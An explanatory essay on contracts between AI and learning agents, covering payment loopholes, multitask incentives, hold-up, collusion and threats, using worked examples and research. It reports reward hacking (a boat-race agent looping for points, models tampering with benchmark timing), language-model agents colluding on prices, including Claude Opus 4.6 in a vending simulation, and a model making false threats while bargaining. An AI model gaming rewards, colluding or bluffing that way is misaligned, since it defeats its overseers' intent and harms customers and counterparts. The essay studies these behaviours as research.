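Suppose new waste appears in half of all steps and the payment is 0.2 per piece removed. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an honest cleaner can remove about 500 pieces, which earns it 100 and leaves it 500 free steps. If it spends half of those free steps dumping waste and the other half removing it, it removes 750 pieces and earns 150. The other agents pay 50 more for a river that is about as clean as before. Dumping and removing waste earns 0.1 per step, so it beats looking for apples whenever the agent would find fewer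 than one apple every ten steps.

The other agents can limit the damage by rejecting the contract. But if a clean river is worth more than 150 to them, they gain by signing even if they know about the dumping.

The best repair is to charge an agent 0.2 for each piece it dumps, so that the charge for dumping cancels the payment for removing. This works only if the contract can identify who dumped the waste. If it can't, the agents could pay the cleaner for every step in which the river is clean. But with only two agents, the payer could avoid paying by dumping waste itself.

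Learning agents do find loopholes of this kind in the rewards their designers give them. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) cite an agent that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, which learned to circle a group of targets that gave points and never finished the race. In 2025, METR described language models that had to make a program run faster and interfered with the timing or copied an answer the scoring software had already computed. None of these cases involved a contract between agents, so they are only indirect evidence that agents would game one.

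### When paying for one task harms another

Payments can also distort honest work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents with several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. In the main version of the model, an agent's cost depends only on its total attention across tasks, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. Similarly, workers in a factory that pays for each item may make more items of lower quality or neglect their machines.

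Paying for results can be worse than paying a fixed wage. Suppose an agent can work up to ten hours a day, split between removing waste and repairing the riverbank. The contract can count the hours spent removing waste but not those spent on repairs. Each task is useless without the other, so the benefit to the other agents is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. The first six hours of work don't reduce the agent's reward, but each further hour reduces it by 1.

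| Contract | Hours removing waste | Hours on repairs | Benefit to the others, before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.5 per hour of removing waste | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On a fixed wage, the agent works six hours and has no reason to refuse when the others ask it to divide those hours equally. If they instead pay it 1.5 per hour for removing waste, it spends all ten hours removing waste, and they pay 15 for no benefit.

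Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract for this reason, even when a good measure of one task is available. More generally, the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the incentives should be for the measurable one. They also cite evidence that electronics firms tend to employ their own salespeople instead of independent representatives when some aspects of the job are hard to measure.

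A fixed wage works better for employees than for reinforcement-learning agents. The agent in the example is willing to do six hours of useful work without extra pay, but a reinforcement-learning agent that gets the same reward whatever it does has no reason to learn either task. Language-model agents may be more like employees, because they have been trained to follow instructions.

Two other remedies apply more easily to learning agents. An employer can restrict competing activities instead of paying more for the desired one. In the hypothetical Cleanup game, this would mean taking away the ability to dump waste. The employer can also give the tasks that are easy to measure to one agent and the rest to another. The first agent can then have strong incentives because it has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect, although the second still needs some reason to work.

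### What the terms leave out

A complete contract would specify a payment for every action in every possible situation, as a forcing contract does in a simulator. Real contracts leave gaps, even when they look complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

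The people who write a contract may fail to foresee a situation, or find it too expensive to cover. They may also leave out events that a court couldn't verify. A party that knows about a likely problem may deliberately not mention it, because mentioning it would reveal information that weakens that party's position.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for many of the same reasons that contracts are, so a mismatch between what designers reward and what they want is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where nobody can define the right reward for every combination of input and output.

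People often fill gaps in a contract with unwritten rules. Suppose someone is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase later appears in her path. She will walk around it even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because if she breaks it she may have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot that gets a reward only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A reinforcement-learning agent under a coded contract is in the same position as the robot, because only the written terms affect its reward.

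Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI systems should learn to consult the norms and institutions around them, as people do. A fixed rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, for example, most people would accept a broken vase, unless the vase is sacred to those patients. They present this as a research agenda and call its central claim a conjecture.

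Language models have already learned many human norms, but they can still write bad terms. Wyse and colleagues give a sample negotiation from the board game CT-Bench in which two copies of GPT-4.1 bargained over who would supply chips for which squares. Blue asked for a red chip for the goal square, which was actually green, and Red included this in its next offer. Blue then noticed that the terms left out a red square on its route, which would have kept it from reaching the goal. The players corrected the terms before they signed.

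This was a coded contract, so only the corrected list counted. In a natural-language contract, the mistaken terms would have remained part of the agreement, and the judge would have had to sort them out at every move. This is another plausible reason natural-language contracts did worse in these experiments.

In its three known mistakes, the judge confused a square with a nearby one that the contract covered. For instance, it let Blue move to a square next to the two the players had agreed on. But the experiments didn't test agents that deliberately wrote ambiguous terms or tried to mislead the judge, so the low error rate doesn't show that a judge could resist them.

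### Hold-up

A gap in the terms can also stop an agent from making a useful investment. Suppose an agent could spend 3 on a barrier that keeps waste out of another agent's stretch of river. The barrier would be worth 4 to the other agent, but only if the builder operates it. Building it would raise welfare by 1.

If their contract doesn't mention barriers, they have to agree on a price after the barrier exists. By then the builder has spent the 3, and a barrier it doesn't operate is worth nothing to it. If they divide the 4 equally, the builder gets 2 and loses 1 overall. It can foresee this, so it never builds the barrier. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

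Oliver Hart and John Moore analysed it in 1988, in a model where a buyer and a seller sign a contract, invest, and then renegotiate once they know the good's value and cost. They showed that the buyer and seller will generally not invest efficiently. In the barrier example, a price between 3 and 4 would be enough if the agents agreed on it before building began, but they would have to think of the barrier in advance.

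Changing who owns the river can help if they don't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise a central result of this research, that control over an asset should go to the party whose decisions not covered by the contract matter most to the joint profit. If the builder owned the other agent's stretch of river and everything produced there, the builder would receive the full 4 and build the barrier. For a learning agent, the equivalent of ownership is a reward that includes everything its work produces.

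A contract can also create a hold-up problem after the agents sign it. If they discover that the agreed action would now reduce their combined reward by 10, they would be better off together cancelling the contract. But if cancelling requires both signatures, the agent that would gain from keeping the contract can demand a payment for its consent. The withdrawal penalties that Sandholm and Lesser studied limit how much that agent can demand.

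Language-model agents in CT-Bench did something close to hold-up. On some boards, both squares next to the goal have the same colour, so one player needs the other's chip for its second-last move. The player that owns these chips may need nothing in return by then, and can break its promise. It did so about 30 per cent of the time without a contract and 21 per cent with a points contract, which could give it points when its partner finished. The experiment does not show whether the partners foresaw this and invested less.

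### Good pay first, no pay later

A principal can exploit an agent that judges its actions by their past results. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an agent whose effort the principal can't see. The agent can make no effort, half an effort or a full effort. Success is worth 1 to the principal in each round.

| | Idle | Half effort | Full effort |
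|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the agent per round | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Chance of success | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

If the principal has to offer the same payment in every round, it can earn at most 1/3 per round, or 333 over 1,000 rounds. It can earn this by paying 1/3 for success and getting half effort, or by paying 2/3 and getting full effort.

The principal can do better by changing the payment. For the first 500 rounds, it pays slightly more than 2/3 and the agent makes a full effort. The principal then pays nothing. In each round, the agent chooses the action that would have earned it the most if taken in every round so far.

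| After round | Idle | Half effort | Full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 83 | 83 |
| 750 | 0 | 42 | −42 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | −167 |

Once the payments stop, the total for full effort falls fastest, so the agent switches to half effort. It then works unpaid for 500 rounds because half effort still looks better than idling. The principal earns 167 in the first half and 250 in the second, or 417 in total. The agent gains 83 in the first half and loses it in the second.

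Many learning algorithms aim for low regret, measured here against always taking the best single action. The agent had no regret by this measure because it earned 0, and no single action would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds.

A stricter measure, swap regret, considers each action separately. It compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned if it had replaced one action with another every time it chose the first. Replacing half effort with idling would have saved the agent 83. A learner that keeps swap regret low therefore can't work for nothing for long. Guruganesh and colleagues note that the principal can do no better against such a learner than to offer the best constant contract.

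The principal also has to know roughly how long the relationship will last. If it ends before round 500, the principal never gets any free work. If it lasts 10,000 rounds, a principal that uses the trick in the first 1,000 and then returns to the best constant contract earns only 83 more than it would have with that contract throughout. That is a gain of 2.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the shorter game. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the advantage a principal can guarantee itself shrinks towards zero as the principal's uncertainty about the length grows.

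Guruganesh and colleagues also prove that, in some problems, an agent using the simpler learning rule and a principal exploiting that rule both earn more than they would under the principal's best constant contract. To avoid the risk of being exploited, an agent can ask for a contract that fixes the payment for the whole relationship. The contracts in the Cleanup experiments fix it within each episode.

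These results are theorems about simplified learners. The experiments in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* show a different kind of exploitation, based on private information. In the hiring game, the Sender gained less by charging for advice than the Receiver lost, so their combined reward fell from 0.60 to 0.57.

In this game, giving the Sender a share of the Receiver's reward can't make its advice more honest. Whenever the Receiver hires a weak student, the Sender gains 1 and the Receiver loses 1. Even if the contract made the Sender bear the whole loss, the Sender would only break even, so it never gains by being honest about weak students.

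### Contracts that harm outsiders

Suppose two agents can each gain 1 by agreeing to dump waste, which reduces a third agent's payoff downstream by 5. If only those two have to sign the contract, together they gain 2 and total welfare falls by 3. The proof for a single proposer doesn't rule this out, because the proposer has no reason to count the losses of anyone whose consent it doesn't need.

Giving the third agent a vote helps only if its refusal prevents the dumping.

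| Who has to agree | Is the waste dumped? | Gain for the pair | Effect on the third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pair | yes | 2 | −5 |
| All three, and a refusal leaves the river clean | no | 0 | 0 |
| All three, but the pair can dump anyway if the third refuses | no | up to 5 | as low as −5 |

In the second case, the pair would have to pay the third agent at least 5 for its consent, which is more than they gain. In the third case, that agent would pay up to 5 to stop them. The outcome is efficient, as the theorem predicts, but the third agent may do no better than if it had no vote. The best protection is therefore a rule that no contract can take effect without the consent of everyone it harms, though identifying those people may be difficult when the harm is spread over thousands of customers.

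Two sellers who want to fix prices face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperation" means keeping prices high, since each gains by undercutting the other. A fine of 1.5 for undercutting would keep their prices high, just as the same fine keeps the two agents cooperating in the running example, but their customers would pay more.

Learning agents can reach high prices even without a contract. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that simple reinforcement-learning agents learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The agents punished price cuts for a while and then gradually returned to high prices, much like forgiving strategies in repeated games.

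Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language-model agents also arrived at prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, found that language-model sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages. Collusion also varied between models and with pressure from authority figures.

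Andon Labs, which has language models run simulated vending-machine businesses, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to fix prices. All of these results come from simulated markets where the agents had no binding contracts. An enforceable contract could make such agreements more stable by removing the incentive to undercut.

Courts in many countries refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, which forces cartels to rely on trust or retaliation. A smart contract would enforce such an agreement automatically unless its designers prevented it. But a written contract leaves evidence that a regulator can find, whereas the agents that Calvano and colleagues studied left no agreement.

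### Threats and races to commit

An agent that can make binding promises can also make believable threats. Suppose an agent can dump waste, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and its neighbour's by 5, and it demands a payment of 3 for not doing so. Without a binding commitment to dump if unpaid, the neighbour can ignore the demand, because carrying out the threat would leave the dumper worse off.

But the dumper could sign a contract with someone else under which it pays a fine of 10 if the neighbour refuses to pay and the dumper doesn't dump. If the neighbour refuses, the dumper is then better off dumping than paying the fine. The neighbour would lose 5 by refusing and 3 by paying, so it pays.

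The neighbour can protect itself by making a binding promise never to pay, if the dumper learns of the promise before making its own commitment. The dumper then has nothing to gain from a threat. The table lists the dumper's payoff first and the neighbour's second.

| | Neighbour stays free to pay | Neighbour binds itself not to pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Dumper binds itself to the threat** | 3 and −3 | −1 and −5 |
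| **Dumper makes no threat** | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before the other does. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, they end up with the worst outcome. The dumper will take this risk if it thinks there is less than a 75 per cent chance that the neighbour has already committed. The neighbour's promise is useful only as a deterrent, because once the dumper has committed, the neighbour would do better if it were still free to pay.

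The same logic leads both agents to commit themselves in the game of Chicken. In experiments without binding contracts, Weis and colleagues found that a learning agent could extort another through repeated play. Language-model agents also make threats when they negotiate. On the CT-Bench boards where only Blue needed help, Red negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points when it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer in a points contract. Red's stronger position may explain part of this gain, since it could manage alone.

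Some of the language models' threats were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 warned its partner, "I proceed independently and you score 0 points", on a board where both players could reach the goal alone. The experiments show that language models use threats in bargaining. But the players could not bind themselves to walk away, so the experiments did not test what they would do with the power to commit.

Limits on promises offer some protection. In the dumping game, a fine has to exceed 1 to make the threat believable. If the staged procedure of Geffner and colleagues let the dumper add at most 0.5 to the fine per round, the dumper would need three rounds, and the neighbour could end the process after the first. Requiring all affected agents to consent to every contract would also let the neighbour block the threat.

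These safeguards work only if agents have no other way to commit. A dumper whose owner has programmed it to carry out its threats doesn't need a contract. Permanent limits on payments can also block useful contracts, since any fine below 1 wouldn't produce cooperation in the running Prisoner's Dilemma. Christoffersen and colleagues similarly suggest limiting transfers to prevent unfair outcomes, but acknowledge that this may reduce welfare.

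### Making conflict less costly

Agents can also try to reduce the damage when threats fail. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider people who let representatives, such as AI agents, play a game for them. The people can agree to change their representatives' instructions. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off than the original instructions would have, no matter how the representatives would have played.

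In the dumping game, the two owners could agree that if their agents end up in conflict, the dumper will release only a tenth of the waste. Suppose this also cuts both agents' losses to a tenth, from 1 to 0.1 for the dumper and from 5 to 0.5 for the neighbour. If the agents otherwise behave as before, both owners gain whenever there is a conflict and lose nothing when there isn't, so they don't need to agree on how likely a conflict is.

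Keeping the agents' behaviour the same is difficult. If the neighbour's agent knew that it risked losing only 0.5, it would refuse to pay 3, and the dumper's owner would have no reason to accept the arrangement. If the dumper's agent knew that it would lose only 0.1 if its threat failed, it would make the threat unless it was about 97 per cent sure that the neighbour had bound itself. Both agents must therefore keep bargaining as if the full losses were at stake, and each owner needs a way to verify that the other's agent does.

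Such an arrangement makes the conflicts that do happen less destructive, but it doesn't prevent extortion. If the neighbour's agent would have paid 3 without the arrangement, it still pays 3.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies program games in which the programs can renegotiate when they would otherwise reach a bad outcome. Under fairly mild assumptions about what the agents believe, each agent prefers a program that will renegotiate. Each can then guarantee itself at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the dumping game, this would limit the neighbour's loss in a conflict to 3 instead of 5, and the dumper would lose nothing.
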